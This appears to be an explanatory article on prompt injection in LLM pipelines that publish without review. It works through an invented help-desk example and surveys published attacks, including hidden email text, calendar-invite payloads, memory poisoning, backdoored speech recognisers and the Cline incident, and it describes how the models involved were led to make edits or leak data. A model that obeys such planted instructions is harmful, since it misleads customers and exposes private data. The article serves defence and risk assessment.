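# Prompt injection in LLM pipelines that can write and publish without human review

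## The pipeline, the transcript and prompt injection

Prompt injection is a security weakness in software that relies on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An outsider gets text into something the model will process, and that text makes the model serve the outsider's aim instead of that of the operator, the person or company that runs the software. The outsider doesn't need a password or access to the operator's machines.

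The weakness is a particular problem in a pipeline, which is a fixed sequence of software steps that includes at least one call to a language model and runs without someone typing each request. Many pipelines process transcripts. A transcript is a written record of what several parties said or typed (in a phone call, meeting, support chat or issue thread), together with its title, the participants' names and any other attached fields. Much of that text comes from people the operator has never met. Untrusted content is any text in the model's input that someone other than the operator could have written or altered. In the transcript of a customer call, that includes everything the customer says, and the name field if the customer filled it in.

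### A help desk in two versions

The following help desk and its figures are invented. It processes 500 customer-call transcripts a day to keep the company's public help pages in line with the problems customers ring about.

In version 1, the model drafts help-page text from each transcript, and an editor approves, corrects or discards the draft before anything is published. In version 2, the operator gives the model a tool, update_article, which replaces the text of a help page. The new text goes live before anyone at the company reads it. Version 2 is attractive because 500 transcripts a day create a lot of reading for an editor.

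Suppose a caller asks an ordinary question about an invoice and, partway through, speaks a sentence telling whatever software processes the call to change the phone number on the billing page. That sentence is the payload, the piece of untrusted content that carries the injection. If the model complies, the result is a hijack, meaning that its output or tool call now serves the caller. In version 1, a hijack puts a wrong number in a draft that goes to the editor, while in version 2 it puts the number on the website, and customers with billing problems call it.

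Version 2 adds two things to version 1, and an operator could adopt either without the other. The first is a write tool, a function that changes something outside the model. The second is an unreviewed output channel, which sends the model's text to readers without a person checking it first.

### One sequence of tokens, and what a tool call is

Software cuts a model's input into tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process until the output is complete.

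At the help desk, the pipeline's code assembles this input by putting the operator's instructions first, then perhaps the current help page, then the transcript with its date, subject line and caller name. Headings or special markers may appear between the parts, but these are tokens too, and the model processes everything as one sequence. The operator can tell which words came from the instruction file and which came from a caller, but nothing in the model keeps the two separate.

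A language model only produces text, so it needs other code to change a web page, through an exchange called a tool call. The developer describes the available functions in the input, and the model can then produce a structured request in an agreed format instead of an ordinary answer. In version 2, the request would consist of the name update_article, the identifier of a help page and the replacement text. Ordinary code recognises the format, extracts those values and runs the function under the pipeline's own login. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes early work that trained models to infer which function to call, when, and with which arguments.

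Because the model only requests actions, an operator can check or refuse them in the code that carries them out. Without such a check, the code can't distinguish a request prompted by a caller's sentence from one that follows from the operator's instructions, because the two have the same form. Each names a real function, supplies valid arguments and comes from a program that has permission to edit the page.

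### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, when Riley Goodside published some experiments with GPT-3, then a leading language model from OpenAI. Goodside asked the model to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore that request and output a silly phrase. GPT-3 output the phrase, and did so again after Goodside added a warning to his prompt that the text might contain tricks. The day after Goodside published these results, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term for this class of attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, says that he coined the term but did not discover the vulnerability.

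One of the first public victims of prompt injection was a Twitter bot that a recruitment startup released within days of the attack being named. The bot used GPT-3 to answer any tweet that mentioned remote work. Strangers wrote tweets that contained the trigger words followed by their own instructions. The bot revealed its original instructions to one of them, and in reply to another it posted that "we" would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. This was possible because anyone on Twitter could write into the prompt and the bot posted its replies under the company's name without review.

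These were direct injections, in which the attacker is the application's own user and types into it. In an indirect injection, the attacker places text in material that the model is given to process, and may never use the application. Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect injection in February 2023. They observe that earlier discussion had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. They showed that an attacker could instead plant text in a web page or an email and wait for another person's system to pick it up. Their targets included Bing's chat assistant, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. When Bing's assistant was open in the sidebar of the Edge browser, text that was invisible to the human reader of a page still affected the model. These qualitative examples on early-2023 systems establish that the attack is possible, but do not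 measure how often it succeeds.

A transcript pipeline has no user typing to it, so the injections that concern it are indirect. A customer who types an instruction into a support chatbot attempts a direct injection against the chatbot, but if a pipeline later processes the chat log, the same words become an indirect injection against the pipeline. An injection can also be spoken. In a 2023 interview included in *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), Willison imagined spies speaking an instruction aloud because they expected a model to analyse the recording. He called this fiction at the time but allowed that it might already be happening.

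The definition is difficult to apply to a transcript because the operator wants the caller's words to influence the output. If the caller reports that the reset button has moved to another menu, the help page should change. Authority separates injection from ordinary input. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect injection as instructions in untrusted content that influence a system beyond the authority granted to that content. A caller has the authority to report a fact about the product, but not to decide what the help page tells other customers.

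In their experiment, an assistant running on GPT-5 recommended one of three options to a simulated user. The supplier of one option controlled only the text that accompanied it, could not alter the public facts about any option, and knew nothing about the user. When that text included instructions to favour the supplier's option and tie it to the user's needs, simulated users chose it more often in all 18 combinations of environment and user model. The average gains in the three environments were 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points. No real person took part, so the figures do not transfer to real customers. But the experiment shows that a hijacked output can stay on topic and rest on true facts while serving someone other than the user, so an editor who looks only for absurdities would miss it.

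Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often use the two words interchangeably. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training, typically to obtain content the model would otherwise refuse to produce, while prompt injection attacks the application around the model. Willison (2024) devoted a post to the difference, and *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a repost of his definitions, includes his test that there is no prompt injection unless someone has joined trusted and untrusted text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, however, counted jailbreaking as part of direct prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Willison called this a misclassification in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*.

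The distinction is worth keeping for operators, regardless of how official taxonomies treat it. Changing the phone number on a billing page doesn't violate any developer's safety policy, so a model that is very good at refusing to explain how to make a weapon can still make that edit when a caller asks for it.

### The comparison with SQL injection, and where it fails

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. SQL is a language that programs use to give commands to a database. A website might look up a customer by inserting whatever the visitor typed into a prewritten command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can end the original command early and add another, such as one that deletes the table of users, and the database will run both.

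As with Goodside's translation prompt, a developer joined trusted instructions to a stranger's text and passed on the result as one string. But SQL injection can be prevented with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and passes the name separately, so the database engine treats the name as a value and never as a command, whatever characters it contains.

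Willison hoped at first for the same arrangement in language models, with one parameter for the instructions and others for blocks of data. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that one of the GPT-3 models already accepted an instruction and an input separately, and that injections in the input still worked. Goodside tried another database remedy by putting the text for translation inside quotation marks, in the style of a standard data format. GPT-3 then translated the attack instead of following it, but Brian Mastenbrook found an injection that got past the quotation marks. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to his original post that the equivalent of a parameterised query looked extremely difficult,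 if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

The fullest account of why the comparison fails is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A database engine executes instructions and stores data or uses it in queries, and the fix for SQL injection works by enforcing that difference. Inside a language model there is only ever the "next token". Known countermeasures include training models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, and marking which part of the input is data. In his view, these try to impose a distinction that the technology does not have.

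David C accepts that such countermeasures make an attack harder, and current models resist many of the crude tricks that worked on GPT-3. But the countermeasures only make an attack less likely to succeed, whereas a parameterised query guarantees that its parameters won't be executed as SQL. Willison has reported on research into "role confusion", which found that models identify the speaker partly from the style of the text. Style has no effect on how a database engine handles a parameter.

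### The positions of the NCSC and OWASP

David C proposes a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", an older term for a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges manipulates into acting on their behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that there is a good chance nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. His argument rests on how the models work and falls short of proof, so a different architecture could overturn it, but an operator deciding about a pipeline today cannot wait for one.

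He therefore advises operators to give up looking for a product that will "stop" prompt injection and instead reduce its likelihood and impact, chiefly through safeguards that limit what the system can do and are not themselves language models. He endorses a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing information from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. He adds that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

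For systems that call tools, David C defines the impact of an attack as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. By that standard, version 2 of the help desk should be judged as if every caller that day could run update_article themselves. Few companies would give the public that access. In version 1, a caller can only submit a draft to an editor, which many websites already let strangers do.

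OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) is a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, from June 2026, also traces prompt injection to the single stream of tokens and links it to six of the ten risk categories on OWASP's list for agents (models that act through tools), according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. In August 2026, OWASP ranked prompt injection first on its general list of risks for language-model applications, for the third time running.

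Despite that ranking, SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* notes that relatively few incidents have been recorded. The danger may have been overstated, or attacks may not have peaked yet. According to David C's history of SQL injection, those attacks peaked around 2010, after the vulnerable technology had already become a core part of many websites. The count may also miss cases like the help-desk one, because a wrong phone number on a billing page looks like a clerical error and will be recorded as one unless someone traces it back to a particular call.

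## How text in a transcript can steer the model

To trace a wrong phone number back to a particular call, the operator needs to know which parts of the transcript an outsider could have written. In most pipelines, an outsider could have written nearly all of them. Besides the caller's words, a transcript includes names and a title, and often chat messages, emails, attachments or links, and different people may be able to write each of these.

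### Who can write each part

Anyone on a call can put words into the transcript by saying them. An employee on the line would probably notice a caller giving instructions to a computer, though they might take it for a joke. When a caller leaves a voicemail, no employee is there to notice. Transcription removes tone and pauses, so a sentence muttered away from the phone looks the same as the rest of the call. Often only the speaker label shows who said it, and the transcription software may have guessed that label from the audio. If the guess is wrong, a new billing number read out by a caller could appear in the transcript as the employee's words.

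A payload can also come from the transcription software. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes speech recognisers trained to append a request for a $5,000 bank transfer whenever a particular person spoke. The transcripts then went to agents that could make transfers in a simulated bank. Another version of the attack kept most of the person's sentence but inserted or removed a "not". Only someone who checked the recording could find either change. But this attack requires access to the recogniser's training, so it is easier for a caller to get a sentence into the transcript by saying it.

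Names and titles get less attention than speech, and few people would look for instructions in them. Participants type their own display names when joining a meeting, and whoever sends an invitation or opens a ticket chooses its title. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, which they disclosed to Google in February 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair put payloads in the titles of Google Calendar invitations. When the recipient asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events, Gemini fetched the titles and processed the payloads in them. Some payloads imitated the markers that close a list of events, so that the words after them looked like a new instruction. In separate demonstrations, Gemini deleted calendar events and opened an apartment's windows through a smart-home system. Google responded with several defences, including requiring users to confirm sensitive actions.

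Chat messages and emails keep their exact characters, including links and symbols that speech can't convey. An email can include text from people who never contacted the company, because a customer who forwards a thread also forwards what others wrote further down, where hardly anyone looks.

Attachments and linked pages can contain text that no person sees. A web page or HTML email may have sentences in a font size of zero, or in comments that browsers don't display. Software that extracts the text often discards the styling and passes the hidden sentences to the model as ordinary prose. Losing the structure also seems to help the attacker. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested payloads like those they had found on real web pages, running 5,200 trials on 13 models. With plain text, compliance reached 8% among smaller models, but it was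 0.2% to 1.1% in formats that preserved the page's structure. The owner of a linked site can also change the page after someone has checked it.

### From the caller's sentence to the tool call

Suppose a caller asks about an invoice and then tells the software to change the number on the billing page. The speech recogniser turns that request into a line of text under the caller's label, between two lines about the invoice. The pipeline's code then places the transcript after the operator's instructions. *PromptShield* (2025), a paper on detecting injections, writes the combined string as p||d, where p is the instruction, d is the data (here, the transcript) and || joins them in that order. The model's response is F(p||d), a function of the whole string, so words in d can alter the response just as words in p can.

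At the help desk, p includes an instruction to correct a help page when a call shows that the page is out of date. A payload about a phone number fits that task well, so the model can comply without abandoning the operator's instructions. If the caller's sentence makes an edit the most likely continuation, the model produces a call to update_article that names the billing page, and the code runs the function. Most of the replacement text is copied from the current page, with the caller's number in place of the company's.

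Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, distinguish between control-flow manipulation, in which injected text changes which tools a model calls, and data-flow manipulation, in which it changes the values the model passes to them. If the invoice question needed no edit, the payload has caused an extra tool call. If the model was already going to edit the billing page to explain something the caller found confusing, the payload changes only a few digits in the replacement text, and a log of tool names and page identifiers looks the same with or without the attack.

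### When influence becomes a hijack

Wen and colleagues define indirect injection by comparing two runs of an agent on the same task. Every tool result is harmless in the clean run, τ, while one result in the other run, τ′, contains an injected instruction. An injection has occurred when Δ(τ, τ′) > 0, where Δ measures how far the runs differ in the actions taken or the results returned. For the help desk, which makes one model call per transcript, the equivalent test is to delete the suspect sentence, run the model again and compare the outputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this relation counterfactual dependence in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to trace what an agent did and why. Two runs on identical input can also differ, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, so a difference between a single pair of runs is weak evidence that the sentence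 caused it.

Influence of this kind is necessary for a hijack but not sufficient. A correct report that the reset button has moved also influences the output, as it should. So does a failed attack, if the model leaves the page alone but notes that someone tried to change a phone number. The definition in *AGENTSYS* starts from text that the researchers already know is an injected instruction, but an operator reading an unfamiliar transcript doesn't know which text, if any, was injected.

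The operator therefore has to ask whether the caller's words could justify the change, as well as whether they caused it. The survey distinguishes the two with the example of a tool output that influences a decision without justifying it. A caller's statement is good evidence that one customer couldn't get through on the listed number, but poor evidence of the new number, which the company can look up in its own directory.

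### Commands, false facts and emphasis

Commands are the most familiar kind of payload, but the crudest ones no longer work very well. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested them in security logs, which resemble transcripts in that outsiders write many of the fields, for instance by trying to log in under an invented username. The study added payloads to 120 malicious entries per condition in artificial logs and had GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, process them. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack classified as harmless. Text that claimed to come from a security administrator succeeded in 68% of cases when the pipeline had no defences.

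Summaries were easier to corrupt. When the payload imitated the end of the log followed by a finished verdict, 96% of the undefended summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. Putting each field inside a labelled tag and telling the model that the contents were untrusted only reduced this to 75%. These figures come from one model and synthetic data. A plausible reason for the difference between the tasks is that a model writing a summary has to decide what to leave out, and a payload can affect that decision without making the model state anything conspicuous. Drafting help-page text from a call also involves deciding what to leave out.

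A false claim can do as much damage as a command. The caller could say that the billing phone number changed last month and give a new one. That statement contains no instructions, so an input detector that looks for them is unlikely to flag it. It also looks like the factual corrections that the pipeline is built to pick up from callers.

A test published by the security company Forcepoint on 25 August 2026 combined commands with false facts. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney built an add-in for the Outlook email program that merged a message's headers and body into one string and sent it to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with a brief instruction to summarise. He then sent an email containing white text in font size zero, so the recipient saw 537 characters while the model received 1,009. The hidden text presented different details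 as the authoritative version and told the model not to mention the notice.

Gibney fixed the criteria in advance and ran the summariser ten times on a clean email and ten times on the injected one. All ten summaries of the injected email contained a false amount of €46,200 and a false date, and omitted the real deadline and a name that appeared in every clean summary. None hinted at a contradiction. Gibney set the model's randomness to zero, so the ten runs were close to one run repeated, and the result is less broad than "ten out of ten" suggests. He acknowledges that he used a single message and a pipeline with no defences, and that he didn't test the hidden text and the instructions separately.

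Speakers can use emphasis to steer a summary without giving the model instructions or saying anything false. In *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, Evron and Schneier (2025) call this AI summarization optimization, by analogy with search-engine optimization. People who know that software will write the official summary of a meeting can phrase their remarks for the software instead of for their colleagues. They speak early or when the topic changes, keep their statements short, repeat them, and introduce them with phrases such as "key takeaway" that match the headings in the summary.

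The essay cites research showing that summarising models give too much weight to the beginning and end of a transcript, but it doesn't measure how well these tactics work in real meetings. They are still hard to detect, because they involve no commands, every sentence may be true, and plenty of people say "the main point is" without thinking about the software. A help-desk caller who keeps calling a minor fault "the main problem with billing" might get it moved to the top of the page. Evron and Schneier mention giving repeated content less weight as one countermeasure, but that would also count against a customer who repeats a complaint because nobody has fixed the fault.

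### Where in a run the payload sits

An agent that gathers information through several tool calls may encounter a payload early, late or never. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) measured how this affects the attack's success, using 20 office tasks such as checking a calendar or summarising a file. Each task normally used three tools in sequence. Rashidi put a payload in the result of one tool and counted a success only if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of a real tool call. The paper's four studies totalled 460 trials.

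With GPT-4o-mini, payloads in the first tool result succeeded in 60% of trials, those in the second in 20%, and those in the third in 10%. None succeeded at the fourth or fifth position. In most of the later failures, the agent had finished its task before reaching the payload, so the decline doesn't show that the model becomes more resistant as a run goes on. Counting only trials in which the payload succeeded or the model resisted it, the payload succeeded in 12 of 18 at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. These samples are too small to establish a trend. The fourth and fifth positions were outside the normal sequence, and the agent reached them only five times.

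Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for injection against agents, with no defences in place. In runs of four rounds, a payload that entered in the first round succeeded 60.53% of the time, compared with 15.38% in the second, 5.88% in the third and none in the fourth. They attribute this to persistence, since a payload stays in the model's input and can affect every later decision. If a pipeline saves notes for future runs, a payload can also outlast the run it entered. The zero in the fourth round may partly reflect how they grouped the runs by length, because an injection that succeeded there would usually lead to another tool call and so to a longer run.

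The help desk's one model call contains the whole transcript, so the payload is already there when the model makes its first decision. The help desk therefore lacks the protection it would have if the payload were on a linked page, which would reach the model later, and only if the pipeline opened the link.

Rashidi ran the same tasks on Claude Haiku 4.5 and recorded no successes at any position. At the first position, the model answered without calling any tool in 9 of the 20 trials, and in the other 11 it called a tool but didn't carry out the attacker's request. The same model gave false figures in every one of Gibney's injected runs. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the requests may explain much of the contrast. Rashidi's requests were unrelated to the user's task, such as forwarding a calendar to a stranger, whereas Gibney asked a summariser to write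 a summary with different details. The request in the billing number payload is closer to Gibney's, because the pipeline routinely makes that kind of edit.

### Payloads found on the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers searched for known phrases, used Gemini to classify the matches and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many came from articles and papers about prompt injection. The remaining injections included pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A small number were written to steal data, and others were written to make an assistant delete the files on its user's machine.

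Google found 32% more malicious cases in the February 2026 snapshot than in the November 2025 one, though its post doesn't include the underlying counts. Google considered the attacks unsophisticated, with many apparently by individuals running experiments or playing pranks, but expected their number and quality to grow.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by Forcepoint on 22 April, describes payloads found on live websites in page comments, invisible text, metadata and, in one case, plain view. One gave complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, another was meant to delete what looks like a backup directory, and several were meant only to redirect visitors or credit an author. The collection shows that people are planting payloads, but it doesn't document one working. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking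 hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Sewani argues that templates shared between sites suggest "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation".

The larger study by Khodayari and colleagues casts doubt on that inference. They examined 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, and confirmed about 15,300 injections. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, which could equally mean that people copy well-known phrases from one another. In the Common Crawl data, site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections, often to keep AI systems away or to identify them. Contributors such as people posting job advertisements wrote 17.6%, and users leaving comments wrote 1.8%.

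All three studies searched for recognisable phrases on public pages. That method would miss a false fact or a well-placed emphasis, and it can't cover private call transcripts. Somewhat more recently, after Forcepoint's August test, Steve Wilson, who co-chairs OWASP's project on generative AI security, told the security company ReversingLabs that he had not seen evidence of routine, large-scale use of the technique in email. He added that software can detect text hidden from a human reader much more easily than it can judge whether a sentence is malicious. Detecting hidden text helps with emails and web pages, but not when a caller speaks a payload aloud.

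### An inventory for the help desk

In the table below, we assume that the help desk's transcripts can include chat messages and follow-up emails with attachments, and that the pipeline opens links. An outsider can write the text of every field except the date and call length.

| Part of the transcript | Who can write it | Would a person notice a payload? | What processing keeps or loses | Possible effect on a help page |
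|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's speech | Any caller | The employee on the line might; nobody would during a voicemail | Loses tone and pauses; the speaker label may be the only mark of origin | A false phone number, or a minor fault at the top of the page |
| Speech labelled as the employee's | The employee, or a caller whose words got the wrong label | Only by replaying the recording | Keeps the words but may attach them to the wrong person | A caller's claim appears as a company statement |
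| Words nobody spoke | Anyone who tampered with the speech recogniser's training | Only by replaying the recording | Gives added words the same form as real speech | A reversed instruction, such as a missing "not" |
| Caller name | The caller, if they filled in the field | Rarely, because staff only glance at it | Keeps every character | An edit that nothing in the conversation explains |
| Subject line | Whoever opened the ticket | Probably, if someone opens the ticket | Keeps every character and places it before the conversation | The model treats a side issue as the main one |
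| Chat message | The customer | The employee handling the chat might | Keeps exact characters and links | A false fact, or a link to a fraudulent page |
| Quoted email | Anyone who wrote in the thread | Unlikely below the latest message | May turn hidden text into ordinary text and merge headers with the body | False details from someone who never contacted the company |
| Attachment | Whoever made or edited the file | Only in the visible parts | May include comments and hidden text; often loses layout | A false procedure that looks like official documentation |
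| Linked page | The site's owner, and anyone who can post there | Not unless someone opens the link, and not if the text is hidden | Often loses the structure that set hidden text apart | Content that changed after the call |
| Date and call length | The company's phone system | Not applicable | Keeps the values | Very little, since a caller controls only when they ring and for how long |

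## What a write tool and an unreviewed output channel each add

The inventory covers how a payload gets into the help desk's input. The damage it can do depends on what else the pipeline can read, what it can change and who receives its output. An operator can work these out from the design before any attack. Two published rules help with this, and both assume some injections will succeed.

### The lethal trifecta

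Willison (2025) set out the older rule in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He argues that an attacker can steal data from any system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

External communication includes sending an email. It also includes loading an image or showing a link for someone to click, because a web address can contain data. If a payload gets the model to write an image address that points to the attacker's server and ends in a customer's account number, any browser that loads the image sends the attacker that number.

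GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, had all three capabilities. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private material. According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed flaws of this kind by blocking the route by which data could leave. This prevents the leak but doesn't make the model any harder to inject.

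The trifecta covers only data theft. A caller who gets a false phone number onto the billing page takes no data from the pipeline, so an operator who checked version 2 of the help desk against the trifecta alone could miss the attack it has most reason to expect.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers changes as well as theft. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
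- B: the agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Meta argues that until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session. A new session starts with a fresh context window, so nothing from the previous input carries over. An agent that needs all three in one session should not operate autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

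The name comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. In 2019, its developers adopted a "Rule Of 2", which Willison (2025) quotes in *Chromium Docs*. Their code may combine at most two of these three: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

In Meta's main example, an assistant reads a user's email and can send replies. An attacker could send spam with instructions to collect the user's private emails and forward them. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or by running it somewhere without sensitive data, which removes B. The developer can also restrict C by letting the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients or by having a person validate each draft.

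The help desk can't give up A, because it has to process text from strangers. Its operator can only deny the model access to sensitive data and systems, or control what the model's output changes and where it goes. In version 1, the editor provides that control.

### Publishing as external communication

Suppose the operator removes update_article and has the model write a short notice about each call instead. Ordinary code then posts every notice on a single public page of current problems. The model has no tools, but the code publishes whatever it writes, and a payload can influence what it writes. If a notice includes a customer's address, the attacker only has to open the page to read it.

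Posting the notice also changes the website, so this design has property C on both counts. An operator who checks only the model's list of tools would miss this, so both rules have to cover the whole pipeline, including the code that handles the output. A pipeline that emails a meeting summary to all invitees also communicates externally if any of them work for another company.

The amount of private data a payload can reach is harder to determine. The help desk processes one call at a time, so a payload spoken by a caller mostly appears alongside that caller's own details. But if the payload comes from a quoted email or a linked page, the model processes it alongside a customer's account number and complaint. The operator might also add the customer's account record, or similar past calls, to help the model write better notices. This can supply the private data an attacker needs, though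 few people would think of it as a security decision.

### The rules applied to four designs

The table assumes the input contains private data about a customer. In the design with a write tool and review, the model can request an edit to any help page, but the code runs update_article only after the editor approves the edit. The design with automatic publishing and no write tool is the page of notices.

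| Design | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | What a payload can achieve | Who sees the result first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed draft, no tools (version 1) | Private data and untrusted content; the editor controls the way out | A and B | False or private text in a draft | The editor |
| Write tool with review | Private data and untrusted content; the editor controls the way out | A, B and C, with human approval | A request to change any help page, including one unrelated to the call | The editor, as a proposed change |
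| Automatic publishing, no write tool | All three capabilities | A, B and C, without supervision | False statements, harmful links or private details on the notice page | Customers or the attacker |
| Write tool and automatic publishing (version 2) | All three capabilities | A, B and C, without supervision | False statements, harmful links or private details on any help page, and the loss of the text that was there | Customers or the attacker |

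The entries for the two reviewed designs depend on whether the editor's software loads images from outside addresses when it previews a draft. If it does, data can leak before the editor reads the draft.

Both rules put the two unreviewed designs in the same class, although a payload can do much more in version 2. A false notice on a page of current problems affects whoever reads that page, while a false number on the billing page affects customers who are already trying to pay. An operator can use the rules to check whether a dangerous combination exists, but not to judge how bad the result would be.

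In either unreviewed design, the attacker may well be the first to see the result, because they know when they called and which page to check. The company may not find out until a customer complains.

### Chosen targets and chosen arguments

With the page of notices, the operator decides in advance where the text will go, but update_article lets the model choose the page. Someone who calls about a reset button can therefore get the billing page changed. The model also chooses the text, so code that checks only whether the function and page are permitted will let a false phone number through.

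Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested whether untrusted text could get private details into the arguments of an otherwise valid tool call. They asked models to prepare a product offer for an invented customer whose age, gender, income bracket and occupation were in the input. A trusted policy governed the use of these details, while an untrusted memo claimed that the call had to include them, for example to meet an audit requirement. They tested five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models on 24 combinations of policy and pressure, for a total of 120 sessions.

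Protected details ended up in the arguments in 20.8% to 75.0% of sessions, depending on the model. Stricter policies reduced the overall rate, from 66.7% under the weakest to 26.7% under the strictest. Under the strictest policy, the DeepSeek models disclosed nothing, but the Claude models disclosed protected details in 8 of 18 sessions. Each combination was run only once, so the differences between models are rough estimates. The researchers recorded the arguments on their own machine without sending them anywhere, so the rates measure what the models proposed, not actual leaks.

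At the help desk, a similar claim in a forwarded email could put a customer's details into an edit to the right page on the right subject.

A write tool can also disclose data even if it isn't meant for sending messages. The security company Miggo demonstrated this with Google's Gemini assistant, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). As in the calendar attack by Nassi and colleagues, the payload arrived in an invitation and took effect when the target asked Gemini about their schedule. This time, the payload contained instructions for Gemini to summarise the target's meetings, including private ones, and save the summary in a new event (Dataconomy, 2026).

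In some company set-ups, the attacker could see that event and read the summary. The payload got past defences against malicious prompts because its instructions looked plausible on their own. Google confirmed the findings and has since mitigated the flaw.

Someone reviewing Gemini's tools might have classed event creation as a change to the user's own calendar and missed that it could also send data out. An operator therefore needs to know both what a tool changes and who can read what it writes, which for update_article is anyone with an internet connection.

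### Text that returns in later runs

In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan describes an attack he calls persistent memory poisoning, in which a payload outlasts its run by getting into an assistant's saved notes. In his scenario for Forcepoint, a travel assistant opens a web page with hidden text that names a fake company as the official provider of emergency bookings. The assistant stores the claim as a useful fact. A month later, the user asks what to do about a cancelled flight, and the assistant recommends the fake company, even though the stored note is the only malicious content in that conversation.

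Faizan illustrates the scenario with a short program that chooses which sentences to remember by matching fixed phrases, without a language model. The program therefore shows how the attack would work, but not how often a real assistant would store the claim. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* mentions demonstrations against commercial products, including ChatGPT and Gemini.

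Businesses have already tried to use the technique for marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Companies typically hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button opened the reader's assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

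These figures count attempts. Microsoft says the attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours others had reported. The method also relies on a user clicking a button, and a transcript pipeline has no user to do that. But the companies were real businesses, not criminals, which suggests that some people who try to influence a help page may see this as ordinary promotion.

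The help desk has no memory feature, but its help pages can act as one. Each edit copies most of the current page, so a false number on the billing page is likely to survive the next edit. By then the number is part of the company's own published text and is no longer labeled as coming from a caller. Deleting the original transcript wouldn't remove it from the page.

The Rule of Two counts properties within a session. Each transcript starts a new session at the help desk, but that session can still read a stranger's words in a page that an earlier session rewrote. To apply the rule properly, an operator has to treat anything the pipeline wrote without review as untrusted when it comes back as input.

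### The Cline case

A write can also affect other software that later uses the result. Cline, an open-source AI coding tool with about five million installs, answered bug reports with an automated job that could not publish software itself but shared storage with another job that could.

Users of Cline report faults by opening issues on GitHub. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a job that started Anthropic's Claude whenever someone opened an issue, to analyse the report and write a first response. *Clinejection* (2026) describes a weakness that the security researcher Adnan Khan discovered in this job later that month. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the job, and it inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. Claude could read and edit files, fetch web pages and run shell commands, so it could start almost any program on the temporary machine that GitHub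 provided.

The job's formal permissions gave it little power over Cline itself. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*, the company's account of the incident, that the job could write to issues but could only read the code. It also had no access to the credentials for publishing Cline. Willison (2026) observes in *Clinejection*, a commentary on Khan's post, that this limited the damage an injection could do directly.

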